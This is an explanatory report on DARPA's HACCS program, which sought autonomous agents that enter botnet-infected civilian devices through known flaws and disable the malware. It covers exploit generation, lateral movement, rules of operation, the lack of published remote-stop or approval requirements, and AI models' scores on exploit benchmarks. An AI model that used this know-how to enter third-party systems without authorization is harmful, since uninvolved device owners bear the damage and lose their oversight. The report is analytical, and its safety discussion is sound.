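# DARPA's HACCS program: safe access to botnet-infected devices and autonomous agents to disable the malware

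## What HACCS was, who built it and what is known of its results

Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military. It targeted botnets, collections of hijacked computers, routers and cameras that attackers use to flood websites, spy and steal. DARPA wanted software that could find infected networks across the internet, enter them through known security flaws and disable the malicious program inside, without harming uninvolved people's equipment. The agency invited proposals in August 2017 and awarded contracts from April 2018. DARPA now lists the program as complete.

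### Botnets and gray space

A botnet is a large set of compromised devices that an attacker controls remotely, usually without their owners' knowledge. Each device runs an implant, a malicious program that carries out the attacker's commands. The attacker directs the implants through command-and-control (C2) traffic. In the simplest arrangement, every implant contacts one server, so seizing that server cuts off the attacker's control of the botnet. Many attackers have moved to peer-to-peer designs, in which the implants pass commands to one another without a central server.

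Mirai, which appeared in 2016, is the standard example. Its implants scanned the internet for cameras, video recorders and home routers, tried a short list of factory-set passwords on each, and reported the devices that let them in. On October 21 of that year, attackers used Mirai devices to flood Dyn, a company that translated website names into network addresses for many large sites. For much of the day, people, especially in the eastern United States, could not reach services such as Twitter and Netflix. Infected cameras still worked, so most owners had no reason to restart them. Restarting a camera removed Mirai, which ran only in memory, but the password stayed the same and the next scan usually led to reinfection.

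Those owners were neither the attackers nor the targets. DARPA calls networks that belong to neither side in a conflict "gray space."

HACCS was to enter gray space through n-day vulnerabilities, software flaws that are already publicly known. (A zero-day is a flaw that is not yet public.) An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Publicly known flaws remain useful to attackers because so many devices never receive the fix, a point the program's manager, Angelos Keromytis, made to prospective bidders in July 2017. *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)* (Keromytis, 2017) cited a Verizon report which found that 99.9% of exploited vulnerabilities had been public for more than a year. DARPA's software could use the same flaws as attackers to enter unpatched devices such as routers.

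### Why DARPA wanted it

DARPA argued in its formal call for proposals, *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017), that better security on the Defense Department's own networks cannot stop a botnet because most of its devices sit in gray space. Keromytis went further and told bidders that most were outside US jurisdiction, where an American court order has no direct force. Neither document gives a count to support these claims, though Mirai, which infected cheap cameras around the world, fits both.

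The usual remedy is incident response, in which someone identifies the owner of an infected device, contacts them and persuades them to clean it. DARPA judged this too slow and too costly for the scale of the problem, and Keromytis showed bidders a chart of botnet sizes whose scale ran to 3.5 million devices. DARPA concluded that a workable method would have to succeed even when the owner didn't know about the infection and took no part in removing it, a requirement that creates most of the program's legal difficulty.

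Another option is to act directly on the infected devices, a form of active defense. Keromytis considered this feasible in principle but "unreliable and unsafe", and cited Welchia, Santy and Hajime as evidence.

Welchia, also known as Nachi, is the most instructive example. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, was spreading through a flaw in Windows. About a week later an unknown author released Welchia, which entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, installed Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. The author also set it to delete itself in 2004. On a single computer this was an uninvited but mostly correct repair. But to find more machines, each copy sent pings, small messages that check whether a computer responds, to long ranges of addresses, and thousands of copies doing this at once overloaded networks. The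 US Navy and Marine Corps intranet slowed badly, and Air Canada's check-in system failed. Because a program can work correctly on each device and still overload the network, testing a HACCS agent on one machine in a laboratory would not have shown whether it was safe.

Santy is an odder choice, because the original worm, from December 2004, was plainly malicious. It used Google searches to find web forums running a vulnerable version of the phpBB software and defaced them. Keromytis gave only the name, but he probably meant a follow-up known as Anti-Santy, which broke into the same forums to patch them. Hajime, discovered in October 2016, spread to the same kinds of devices as Mirai and closed several of the network ports that Mirai and its relatives used to get in. It displayed a message from its author, who claimed to be a "white hat" (a well-meaning hacker) securing some systems. Researchers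 found no attack function in it. But the author was anonymous and could send new code to every infected device at any time, so the owners' safety depended on a stranger's continued good will. Hajime's protection also disappeared when a device restarted.

DARPA wanted the useful part of these worms without their dangerous behavior. In its solicitation, the agency wrote that active defense was not precise or predictable enough and might cause "processing issues or other side effects".

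### Four technical areas

DARPA divided the work into four technical areas (TAs), and each depended on the ones before it.

TA1 was to find infected networks and fingerprint them, which means using network evidence to work out which devices and software versions they contain. A fingerprint that shows a particular router running two-year-old software, for example, indicates which known flaws the router probably has. TA2 was to produce exploits that used such flaws without disrupting the device's normal functions. TA3 was to build the agent, a program that the exploits would deliver into the infected network. The agent would move through the network, find the implants and neutralize them without step-by-step human direction. TA4 was to integrate the parts into one system and supply the means of neutralizing an implant.

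DARPA also expected TA1 teams to provide the information an agent would need to avoid any networks or devices that might be off limits. A fingerprinting error could send the wrong exploit to a device or put an agent somewhere it had no permission to be.

Fingerprinting devices from outside their network is hard because most homes and offices put all their devices behind one public address, a practice called network address translation. An observer on the internet therefore sees the traffic of a laptop, a printer and an infected camera mixed together. Mobile carriers do the same for large numbers of customers. DARPA asked bidders to explain how they would deal with this and with attackers who hide their C2 traffic.

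The agency planned three phases of 16 months each, with all four areas working in parallel, and told bidders to assume a start on April 2, 2018. That put the planned end in the spring of 2022. TA1's targets rose as follows:

| Phase | Share of global IP addresses to characterize | Accuracy of botnet detection and fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% |
| 2 | 25% | 90% |
| 3 | 80% | 95% |

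DARPA set these goals before the work began, and even the last is weaker than it looks, because the table of targets gives a single accuracy figure that does not separate missed infections from false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one network in a hundred is infected and that the system judges 95% of infected networks and 95% of clean ones correctly. Among 10,000 networks, it would flag 95 of the 100 infected ones and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so more than five in six of the flagged networks would have no botnet in them. DARPA evidently expected some false alarms, since it wanted agents to shut down cleanly if they found that a network was free of infection, though by then they would already have broken in.

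One bidder asked how anyone would check the first-phase figure. Keromytis replied that strong proposals would include a convincing plan for doing so, and that DARPA would try to validate the figure with other data sources. Each contractor was to evaluate its own work, then give its data and prototypes to DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory for an independent check. The integrator (TA4) was to evaluate the whole system, so DARPA barred any organization chosen for that role from working in the other three areas. The integrator's last milestone was a demonstration in a Defense Department exercise.

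### The contractors

Aarno Labs, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, won its contract on April 2, 2018, the start date DARPA had assumed. Sotera Defense Solutions followed on April 5, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Kudu Dynamics joins DARPA trusted computing project to devise cyber security*. DARPA had received 30 offers, according to *Sotera Conducting Cyber Research for DARPA*, published by AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications and electronics. Kudu Dynamics joined on April 10, and AFCEA's *DARPA Selects Two More Companies for Research into Malicious Cyber Identification* also names Systems and Technology Research and Arizona State University as participants.

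Two later announcements concern the search for botnets. Georgia Tech's *Faster Detection, Cleanup of Network Infections are Goals of $12.8 Million Project* (2018) describes Gnomon, a system that was to spot infections within 24 hours from suspicious network traffic, such as contact with addresses known to host malicious activity. The researchers planned to try it on several petabytes of data with two large US telecommunications companies, and hoped to keep a "continuously-updated dossier of every address in IPv4 space", the older and still widespread system of internet addresses. Packet Forensics, a security company in Virginia, received its first $1.2 million on August 30, 2018, according to the award notice reproduced in SAM Daily's *Automate Finding and Fingerprinting of Botnet Infrastructure* (2018). Defense One's *DARPA Wants to Find Botnets Before They Attack* (2018) reported that a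 DARPA spokesperson had confirmed the work was on finding botnets. Two additions of $10 million each brought the contract to $21.2 million, the figure in AFCEA's *Packet Forensics is Working on Countering Cyberadversary Systems with Autonomy for DARPA*.

| Contractor | Contract value | Technical area | Source for the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarno Labs | $6.5 million | not stated | Military & Aerospace Electronics |
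| Sotera Defense Solutions | $7,284,383 | not stated | AFCEA |
| Kudu Dynamics | $7,913,091 | not stated | AFCEA |
| Systems and Technology Research | $8,701,466 | not stated | AFCEA |
| Arizona State University | $7,474,245 | not stated | AFCEA |
| Georgia Tech | $12.8 million | not stated; the work described fits TA1 | Georgia Tech |
| Packet Forensics | $21.2 million | TA1 | AFCEA |

Trade press coverage is unreliable on which contractor did which work. Military & Aerospace Electronics credited Packet Forensics with building exploits and autonomous agents as well as detection. But the passage closely follows DARPA's description of the whole program, and the magazine had already used much the same text for Sotera, Aarno Labs and Kudu Dynamics. It also described the infected machines as military ones, which misses the reason for the program.

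Together the seven contracts come to about $71.9 million. If Georgia Tech's work belonged to TA1, at least $34 million of that, nearly half, was for finding botnets. These figures are ceilings, not amounts spent. At signing, for example, DARPA committed only $252,000 of Sotera's $7.3 million.

On January 4, 2021, around the planned start of the third phase, DARPA made a small award of $426,992 to Trail of Bits, a security company in New York. SAM Daily's *Award Notice for Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)* (2021) carries the program's name but not its solicitation number. It instead gives the number of DARPA's *I2O Office-wide BAA* (2018), a general call for ideas from the Information Innovation Office, which ran HACCS. The notice does not describe the work, so Trail of Bits may have built a component, tested somebody else's or done something only loosely related.

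### Budgets, planned tests and results

DARPA's fiscal 2020 budget request, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (March 2019), lists $15.248 million for HACCS in fiscal 2018, $19.000 million for 2019 and a request for $22.500 million for 2020. The agency attributed the 2020 increase to continued development, integration of prototypes and larger demonstrations.

In fiscal 2019 DARPA planned to work with "transition partners", the organizations that might eventually use the technology, and to test the agents in synthetic environments, which are artificial networks built for the purpose. For 2020 it planned to evaluate the agents' behavior in "contained environments". Neither plan involved releasing an agent into a stranger's network. Keromytis had told bidders in 2017 to expect some testing "in real conditions as opportunities arise", but did not say which conditions or whose networks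 he meant. Real conditions could include watching live internet traffic, which TA1 needed anyway, so the phrase is not evidence that an agent ever entered a private home or company.

The intended users were US agencies with the legal authority to run such operations. In the 2020 budget request, DARPA planned to work out with its partners how the technology might fit into their existing systems, an early step in a handover. DARPA also invited bidders for the integration work to offer up to two optional years after the main program, partly to leave time for the handover. DARPA's program page names no agency or company that adopted any part of HACCS.

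That page does not report any results either. It still describes in the future tense what the program "will investigate", above a notice that the work is complete and the page is no longer maintained. "Complete" is an administrative status and does not show whether TA1 reached 95% accuracy, whether the integrated system appeared in a military exercise, or whether any agent proved safe enough to use.

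Technical records should still exist, because DARPA required every contractor to deliver its source code, with documentation after each phase, and a final technical report with lessons learned. The agency encouraged open-source software and planned to run the program at the unclassified level, but it also expected some contracts to forbid contractors from publishing any information or results without its permission, because the work might reveal the performance of military systems. Defense Department policy leaves fundamental research, the kind that scientists ordinarily publish, as unrestricted as possible, and DARPA allowed for a subcontractor to do such research even where the main contractor's work was restricted. DARPA would have good reason to keep quiet about a working tool for entering other people's networks, and it might keep just as quiet about a failed one, so its silence is not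 evidence of either outcome.

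## Gaining access without disrupting the device

TA2, the second technical area of HACCS, aimed to turn public information about known flaws into what DARPA called non-disruptive exploits. These were meant to establish a first presence in an infected network "without affecting legitimate system functionality", and then to help the agent move between devices once it was inside.

Read strictly, that definition of "non-disruptive" allows no side effects, but Keromytis interpreted it more loosely. When a bidder asked whether any impact on an infected network was acceptable, such as cutting off ordinary traffic along with the botnet's, he replied that DARPA preferred to minimize side effects and that teams had to understand and quantify any they could not avoid.

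### Which flaws and which devices

When a bidder asked whether TA2 teams could look for zero-days, Keromytis answered "Just n-days" and gave no reason. DARPA had no general objection to zero-day research. Its separate Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security (CHESS) program aimed to find and address unknown flaws by having people and machines analyze software together, according to I-Connect007's *Applying Computer-Human Collaboration to Accelerate Detection of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*.

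Restricting the agents to publicly known vulnerabilities has practical advantages. An automated system can use the public record of a flaw as a starting point. The government also does not have to hide a flaw from the manufacturer to keep using it, and a botnet operator who captures the agent does not learn of a flaw that nobody can yet patch.

This restriction limits which infected devices can be reached. A device with up-to-date software may still carry an implant, because attackers also get in through weak passwords, as Mirai did. DARPA partly allowed for this by including credential reuse, the use of one password in several places, among the weaknesses it wanted bidders to consider. It also wanted techniques for finding flaws in the implants themselves, since malware writers make programming mistakes too.

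Any internet-connected device was in scope. DARPA asked for entry techniques specific to household and industrial devices. It was also interested in reaching a network through an uninfected device neighboring the infected one, or through the cloud service that the uninfected device relies on. Keromytis confirmed that gray networks could include the electrical grid and manufacturing, and that the rules of operation would determine whether an agent should act there. A single disruption rate for all these devices would hide differences in severity, since restarting a doorbell camera is a nuisance but restarting a factory controller could stop production.

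### From a vulnerability record to an exploit

The work starts with information about a software flaw. DARPA suggested the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalog of such flaws, as a source, and warned that the available information might be only an English description, a partly structured database entry or a small program that tests for the flaw. One description used in later research states in a single sentence that a named module fails to check the length of some uncompressed data, which can cause a heap buffer overflow (the program writes past the end of a block of memory). A specialist can identify the module, the missing check and the type of error from that sentence, but not which input reaches the faulty code or which of the many products containing the module are vulnerable.

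A TA2 system had to extract the useful facts and then find the corresponding code. Keromytis proposed using natural language processing, software that extracts meaning from ordinary text, to direct the analysis toward the part of a program already known to be faulty, which greatly narrows the search. But the "complex software running on real operating systems" that DARPA named as a main challenge may contain millions of lines of code, and manufacturers of cheap devices often do not publish theirs. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which even security experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report, and much longer when the report came without a working demonstration.

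The next stage was generating the exploit, for which DARPA meant to build on cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and exploit flaws without human help. Keromytis listed them among the recent advances that made HACCS possible. They debuted publicly in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. In the final, held in Las Vegas in August 2016, seven systems competed for almost ten hours, finding and patching flaws in their own software while attacking the same flaws in their opponents' copies. DARPA announced Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, as the presumptive winner of the $2 million first prize.

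Most of these systems combined two methods. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to find ones that crash it. Symbolic analysis treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out which values would make the program follow a particular path. Fuzzing is fast but gets stuck when the program requires one exact value. Symbolic analysis can often supply that value, though it becomes very slow on large programs.

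The contest was a much easier setting than the internet. DARPA had written the software specially for it, to run on a tiny operating system with only seven system calls, the requests that a program can make of the operating system. Linux has more than three hundred. A team lost points if its patches broke or slowed its own software, but the scoring formula did not penalize an exploit's side effects on an opponent's machine, which were what HACCS most needed to control.

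### Flaws other than memory corruption

The Grand Challenge systems specialized in memory corruption errors, which let an input overwrite parts of a program's memory. DARPA wanted TA2 to go beyond these to flaws in web and mobile applications, gaps in privilege control and credential reuse. Keromytis's examples included web and command injection (input that a program wrongly runs as an instruction), authentication bypass and privilege escalation.

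He also listed the obstacles. Fuzzing and symbolic analysis worked best on programs compiled to machine code, whereas web interfaces often use interpreted languages, which another program runs line by line and which differ in how they execute. The inputs differ as well, since triggering a web flaw may take several requests in the right order rather than one malformed file. Determining test conditions, which Keromytis mentioned only in passing, is probably the hardest. Memory corruption tends to cause a crash, which a testing system can detect without any information about what the program should do. But nothing crashes when a router shows its settings page to someone who never logged in, so the system can detect that failure only if it has information that the page should be private.

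The flaws that were harder to automate are often less disruptive to use, which was awkward for HACCS. Bypassing a login check usually leaves the program's memory intact, while a memory corruption exploit deliberately damages a running program and relies on controlling the result.

### Targets without a limit on disruption

DARPA expected TA2 to produce 10 n-day exploits in the first phase, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third. It also wanted one additional class of vulnerability in the first phase and two in each later phase, for a total of five if each phase had to add new classes.

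These targets include no maximum rate of disruption. Keromytis's slides list three metrics for TA2: the number of exploits, the coverage of vulnerability classes and the stability of the exploits. The phase table has figures only for the first two. Under the table alone, a team could have met the final target with 1,000 exploits that each crashed one device in ten. But DARPA described accurate measurement of stability and side effects as one of TA2's primary challenges, called the table "indicative of expected progress" and invited bidders to propose further metrics, so individual contracts may well have included a limit.

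Verifying any such limit would have taken many trials. To show with 95% confidence that an exploit disrupts fewer than one device in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 trials, even if none fails. An exploit with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing that many trials (0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is about 0.05) and a higher chance of passing fewer. Testing 1,000 exploits would take about three million trials, and more to cover different device models or software versions. The trials would also have to resemble real use, because a router that survives an exploit on a laboratory bench with no traffic may crash while a family is streaming video.

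Research suggests that even skilled people struggle to make exploits reliable. In *Playing for K(H)eaps* (2022), Zeng and colleagues interviewed specialists about the techniques they use to make exploits for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, work more consistently. They then tested those techniques on 17 real exploits, all of which depended on the layout of the heap, an area of memory that shifts with whatever else the computer is doing. Many of the specialists were wrong about which techniques helped. By combining existing techniques with a new one, the researchers raised the success rate by about 136% on average. Because no success rate can exceed 100%, a gain that large means at least some of the exploits had originally failed more often than they worked, and a failed kernel exploit often crashes the whole machine. The study does not show how often a successful exploit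 left the computer unstable.

### Entering a misidentified device

An exploit for one version of a router's software may crash another version because the memory layout or the processor differs. DARPA therefore asked bidders how their exploits would remain stable, safe and non-disruptive "even in the presence of devices that are incorrectly fingerprinted". A good answer would favor methods where a misidentified device rejects the attempt and keeps working.

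To see why accurate identification mattered, suppose that an exploit is used on 100,000 devices and disrupts 2% of the misidentified ones and 0.1% of the others. These rates are invented. The example uses DARPA's three accuracy targets for TA1 and assumes that they describe the share of devices identified correctly.

| Fingerprinting accuracy | Misidentified devices | Disrupted among these | Disrupted among the rest | Total disrupted |
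|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20,000 | 400 | 80 | 480 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 200 | 90 | 290 |
| 95% | 5,000 | 100 | 95 | 195 |

Better fingerprinting reduces disruption, but with diminishing returns. From the first row to the last, the number of misidentified devices falls by three quarters, but the number of disrupted devices falls by only about 60%. At 95% accuracy, nearly half of the disruption comes from correctly identified devices. Perfect identification would still leave 100 devices disrupted, and beyond that point only a more stable exploit would reduce the number much further.

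The number of disrupted devices also grows with the size of the operation. Against a botnet of 3.5 million devices, the largest on Keromytis's chart, the 95% row would mean about 6,800 disrupted devices. That error rate of 0.2% would be excellent in a laboratory report, but it is uncomfortable here because each device belongs to someone who did nothing wrong and may not know why it stopped working.

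### What AI models can now do with a known flaw

HACCS ended before language models could do much of this work, but they can now do a large part of it. CyberGym, a test from the University of California, Berkeley, gives models a starting point close to TA2's. It contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects. For each flaw, the model receives a short description and the source code from before the fix, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw.

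When the CyberGym test appeared in June 2025, the best systems scored about 20%. Wang and colleagues report 17.9% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and 22.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 when it reasoned at length before answering. Anthropic's Mythos reached 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies now report more than 90%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* by the security company depthfirst. The company considers the test largely used up, partly because some of the remaining failures come from mismatched descriptions and quirks of the test setup. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, its *System Card* (2026) listed four tests of cyber capability, which no longer included CyberGym.

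In CyberGym, however, a model succeeds by crashing a program. The researchers run the model's input on a copy of the program with added checks, which deliberately stop the program when it misuses memory. The input passes if it crashes the old version but not the fixed one. This is a sound way to prove that a model has found the right flaw, but TA2 of HACCS was supposed to prevent crashes. The test also covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs, and it supplies source code that the owner of a cheap camera, or a team trying to enter it, may never see.

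Turning a flaw into access is harder. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues describe a vulnerability as "not yet an attack" and test whether models can turn one into an attack, for example by reading files or running code without permission. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym but only 39.5% on ExploitGym, as CyberMaterial reported. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI's later model, GPT-6 Cyber, released in November 2026, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, and that it reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them.

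The 948 flaws come close to TA2's final target of 1,000. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost of the run that validated and patched them at $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 each. The comparison with TA2's target favors the model because all 948 are in a single piece of software. They are also local privilege escalation flaws, which give full control to somebody who already has limited access to the machine, so an agent could not use them to get into a stranger's router from the internet.

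Models do much worse at finding web flaws from the outside. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* tests them without source code or hints, and in November 2026 the best model solved 22 of 100 exercises. TA2's task was easier in one respect, because it would have had a published description.

None of these scores measures how often access is gained without harm. The published design closest to such a measure may be *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on 25 real systems with many kinds of web flaw and used code to check for changes in each system's functions and health. Its headline results cover how often models detected, exploited or patched a flaw, with exploit scores between 32.5% and 67.5%, but do not include a separate figure for damage.

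Research on repairs shows why that figure matters. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of 2026 to fix six serious flaws. They accepted a fix only if it closed every known route of attack and did not mistakenly change the application's behavior. Few patches qualified. Of the rest, some passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw, and others fixed the flaw but subtly changed what the program did.

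## What the agents could decide and how they were to be kept safe

An exploit from TA2 would give HACCS access to one device, and the TA3 agent would then take over. DARPA expected the agent to work in "partially known or fully unknown" networks, since a fingerprint taken from the internet may miss devices behind the router.

### From entry to exit

Once inside, the agent would have to look for other devices and for signs of the botnet, such as traffic to a known C2 address. It would then move laterally, from one device to another inside the same network, using more TA2 exploits or a reused password. If it could enter the infected device, it would act on the implant. Otherwise, it could move to another device that the implant's traffic passed through, such as the router, and block the traffic there.

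DARPA did not say what "neutralization effects" TA4 would supply to stop an implant, but ending the malicious program or deleting its files are obvious candidates. Because the work was split between TA3 and TA4, a badly designed effect from another contractor could damage a permitted device even if a TA3 team had proved that its agent reached only permitted devices.

DARPA wanted the agent to shut down cleanly when it had finished or had determined that the network had no botnet. Ruling out a botnet is hard because an implant may stay silent until the attacker sends a command. A short search will miss some idle implants, but searching longer means running an uninvited program in someone else's network for more time.

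GrammaTech, a maker of software analysis tools, won a four-year, $6.2 million contract for work that fits TA3, although its announcement does not name the technical area. GrammaTech and its partner, Assured Information Security, planned a system that would identify infected devices and send agents to neutralize the malware without taking those devices offline. The announcement describes goals but no results.

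### What the rules fixed and what they left open

DARPA called the limits set in advance "rules of operation". Keromytis asked TA3 teams to find ways to encode "bounding boxes and terminating conditions", which are limits on where an agent may go and events that must make it stop. The table, based on the solicitation and his answers to bidders, shows who or what was to make each of the main decisions.

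| Decision | Made by |
|---|---|
| Which networks and devices are off limits | Rules of operation |
| How far the agent may move | Rules of operation |
| Whether and how to act in critical infrastructure | Rules of operation |
| How long the agent may stay | Rules of operation, for a limited time only |
| What must make the agent stop | Rules of operation |
| Which route to take | Agent |
| Whether to enter the infected device or block its traffic from elsewhere | Agent |
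| Whether a device has an implant | Agent |
| How certain the agent must be before it acts | Not specified |
| What to do about a device it cannot identify | Not specified |
| How much disruption one removal may cause | Not specified |
| Whether to fix the weakness that let the botnet in | Not specified |
| Whether a person approves each step or can stop the agent remotely | Not specified |

A bidder asked whether an agent could stay on a device to keep future bots out. Keromytis answered that the rules might allow this for a limited time, which ruled out a permanent guard like Hajime. But a device that keeps its old password or unpatched software is open to reinfection, as Mirai's cameras were. Fixing the weakness would protect the device for longer, though it would change somebody else's device more deeply and could break it.

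DARPA published nothing about HACCS that requires a person to approve each step or a way to stop an agent remotely, including in the solicitation, Keromytis's briefing, *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) and the program's web page, *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems*. Individual contracts may have included such a requirement. DARPA said that government cyber operators might take part in its test scenarios, so people may well have supervised the trials.

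Requiring a person to approve every step would have defeated much of the purpose of using autonomous agents. Even at one minute per device, a botnet of 3.5 million devices would take about 58,000 hours, or 29 years of full-time work for one person. A remote stop needs far less labor, but it depends on a communication channel that an attacker might block or imitate. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (Kott, 2023) gives this danger as one reason for letting defensive software act alone.

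A timer could make each agent delete itself after an hour, which would provide some protection even without a channel. But thousands of faulty HACCS agents could do a lot of damage in an hour. Welchia overloaded networks even though each copy was doing what its author intended.

### Stealth and precision

When a bidder asked how much stealth mattered, Keromytis replied that it was not a primary concern, and the solicitation confirmed this for the TA3 agents. Most software that enters computers uninvited tries to hide, but an agent that does not need to hide has no reason to erase logs or switch off security software, both of which could harm the owner. However, the implant may detect such an agent and resist it.

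Another bidder asked whether precision mattered or whether "kitchen sink" approaches, which use every available method against the implant, were acceptable. Keromytis called precision an important part of safety and reliability. This fits his demand that teams quantify any side effects they could not avoid, because the side effects of one narrow method are much easier to measure than those of ten methods used at once.

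### Simulated networks and mathematical proof

DARPA set two kinds of target for TA3. One was based on testing and the other on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification.

| Phase | Simulated topologies | Agent code verified | Rules of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30% | no target |
| 2 | 1,000 | 75% | formally specified |
| 3 | 10,000 | 95% | formally verified |

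A topology is a map of which devices connect to which. The agent had to move through each simulated network and affect the implants. Keromytis also indicated that the botnet would spread during test runs, so an agent could clean one device while the implant was infecting another.

The table has no minimum success rate, although Keromytis listed success rate and speed among TA3's metrics. If an agent completed all 10,000 topologies without breaking a rule, this would show with 95% confidence that it broke a rule in fewer than about 3 networks in 10,000, provided that the networks it later entered resembled the simulated ones. That condition is hard to meet for home networks, which contain old printers, unofficial software and devices whose makers have gone out of business. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) similarly warns that current AI agents for security testing can do well in controlled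 tests but "fail silently" on realistic targets.

A proof can cover every situation the specification allows, whereas testing covers only the situations somebody tries. DARPA asked for "correct-by-construction or equivalent assurances". In correct-by-construction development, engineers first write a precise specification, then derive the program from it with tools or steps that preserve the specified properties. DARPA had already funded this approach in *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems* (HACMS), a program that sought to generate code partly automatically from formal specifications. Fisher (2025), in *NDSS 2025 Keynote*, reports that skilled red teams, specialists who play the attacker, could not compromise the platform that HACMS had hardened.

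Keromytis also suggested contract-based programming, in which each part of a program has a contract stating what must be true before the part runs and what it guarantees afterwards. For example, the part that moves an agent to a new device might require that the device is on the permitted list and that time remains, and guarantee that the agent touches no other device on the way. A checking tool then checks every use of this part and rejects any that could break the requirement. If all the contracts fit together, engineers can draw conclusions about the whole agent without examining every possible run.

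The percentages in the table do not show which parts of the code would be verified. A 20,000-line agent that was 95% verified would still have 1,000 unproved lines, and it matters a great deal whether those lines format a log message or check whether a device is off limits. DARPA also expected teams to verify 30% of the code in the first phase, before anyone had to specify the rules of operation formally, so those early proofs may have concerned something more basic, such as the absence of memory errors. DARPA did not define "formally verified" rules. The phrase could mean that the rules do not contradict one another, that the agent always obeys them, or both. Neither would show that the rules cover every kind of harm.

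### Three outcomes in one home

Keromytis illustrated TA3 with a small network that included a router, a smart-home hub, an infected PC, a printer and a smartphone. The following cases use that network, but the events are invented.

In the best case, the agent enters through an old flaw in the router and detects the PC contacting a known C2 address. It gets into the PC with a password the owner also used for the router. It finds the implant, stops it, deletes its file and checks that the PC's other programs still work. Then it removes itself from both devices. The owner notices nothing, and the router still has its old flaw.

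In another home the PC is fully patched, so the agent cannot enter it and stays on the router to block the implant's traffic. This is harmless if the implant uses an address that nothing else in the house needs. But Keromytis pointed out that some attackers had moved their C2 to social networks. If the implant reads its commands from posts on a popular site, blocking the site stops the implant but also locks out the owner. A more selective block may be impossible, because encryption hides from the router which page the PC is requesting. The block also ends when the agent reaches its time limit and leaves, so after a few hours without the site, the household still has an infected PC, and the implant can reconnect.

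In the last case, the rules forbid the agent to access medical equipment. TA1 has labeled the hub as an ordinary light controller, but it also relays readings from a patient's heart monitor to a clinic. The agent finds the label on the permitted list and enters the hub, which restarts and interrupts the readings.

The agent in this case has obeyed all its rules. Its designers could have proved that it acts on a device only when the device's label is on the permitted list. The patient, however, needs it to act only on devices that are actually of a permitted kind. The proof guarantees this only if the labels are correct, and analyzing the agent's code cannot establish that, because it depends on the hub.

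Some labels would be wrong even if TA1 met DARPA's final accuracy target of 95%. If that figure applied to each device separately and errors were independent, about 23% of homes with five labels, like this one, would have at least one wrong label (1 − 0.95^5). Most of these errors would be harmless because mistaking one permitted device for another breaks no rule, though it may lead to the wrong exploit.

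Engineers can reduce the danger by keeping the agent out of every device it is uncertain about, or by requiring two independent kinds of evidence before it enters. Either measure would leave more implants running. The agent could also inspect the hub more closely first, but the inspection may cause a fragile device to fail.

### NATO's agent for its own systems

At about the time HACCS started, a NATO research group was designing an agent that makes a useful comparison. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes software that would run on a military vehicle, ship or drone and fight malware there. It was a design for future development, and the group knew of no existing agent with such abilities.

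The NATO group expected enemy malware to search for its agent and destroy it, so the design called for hiding the agent through camouflage and deception. In most other respects, the agent's limits were tighter than those of HACCS. A human operator or an authorized process would install it, and it could delete or quarantine software only on the computer where it resided. It could copy itself only to another friendly computer and only under exceptional conditions, whereas moving between strangers' devices was a basic function of a HACCS agent.

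Kott and colleagues also required that a remote controller be able to observe, direct and modify the agent. DARPA's published texts on HACCS include no such requirement. Kott and colleagues accepted that remote control would often fail in battle, when the enemy jams communications or the vehicle must keep radio silence. A stop command would reach an agent on a home router with a working internet connection much more easily.

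The group admitted that its agent might "break" a friendly computer, and argued that commanders must weigh this risk against the death or destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. That argument is weaker for HACCS. The military owns the vehicle the agent might break and runs the mission it might save, but the owner of an infected camera bears the risk of a repair that would mostly benefit the people the botnet would have attacked.

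There is also an old objection to "good viruses", programs that spread by themselves to do something helpful. Kott and colleagues replied that their agent would spread only among authorized, cooperating computers and only in military settings. Neither answer applied to HACCS, because its agents were to enter civilian networks whose owners might not know about them.

### AI agents in a university network

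In 2017 Keromytis hoped that agents could learn to navigate by generalizing from human operators in cyber exercises and from attackers' behavior. Language models have since made agents like these practical. Lin, Jones and colleagues tested several in a live network in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025). Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find security flaws.

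The network belonged to a large research university's computer science department and had about 8,000 devices in 12 subnets, or sections. Ten professionals and several AI systems searched it for flaws. The researchers built one of these systems, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models that work in parallel. The better of two ARTEMIS versions came second overall, behind one professional.

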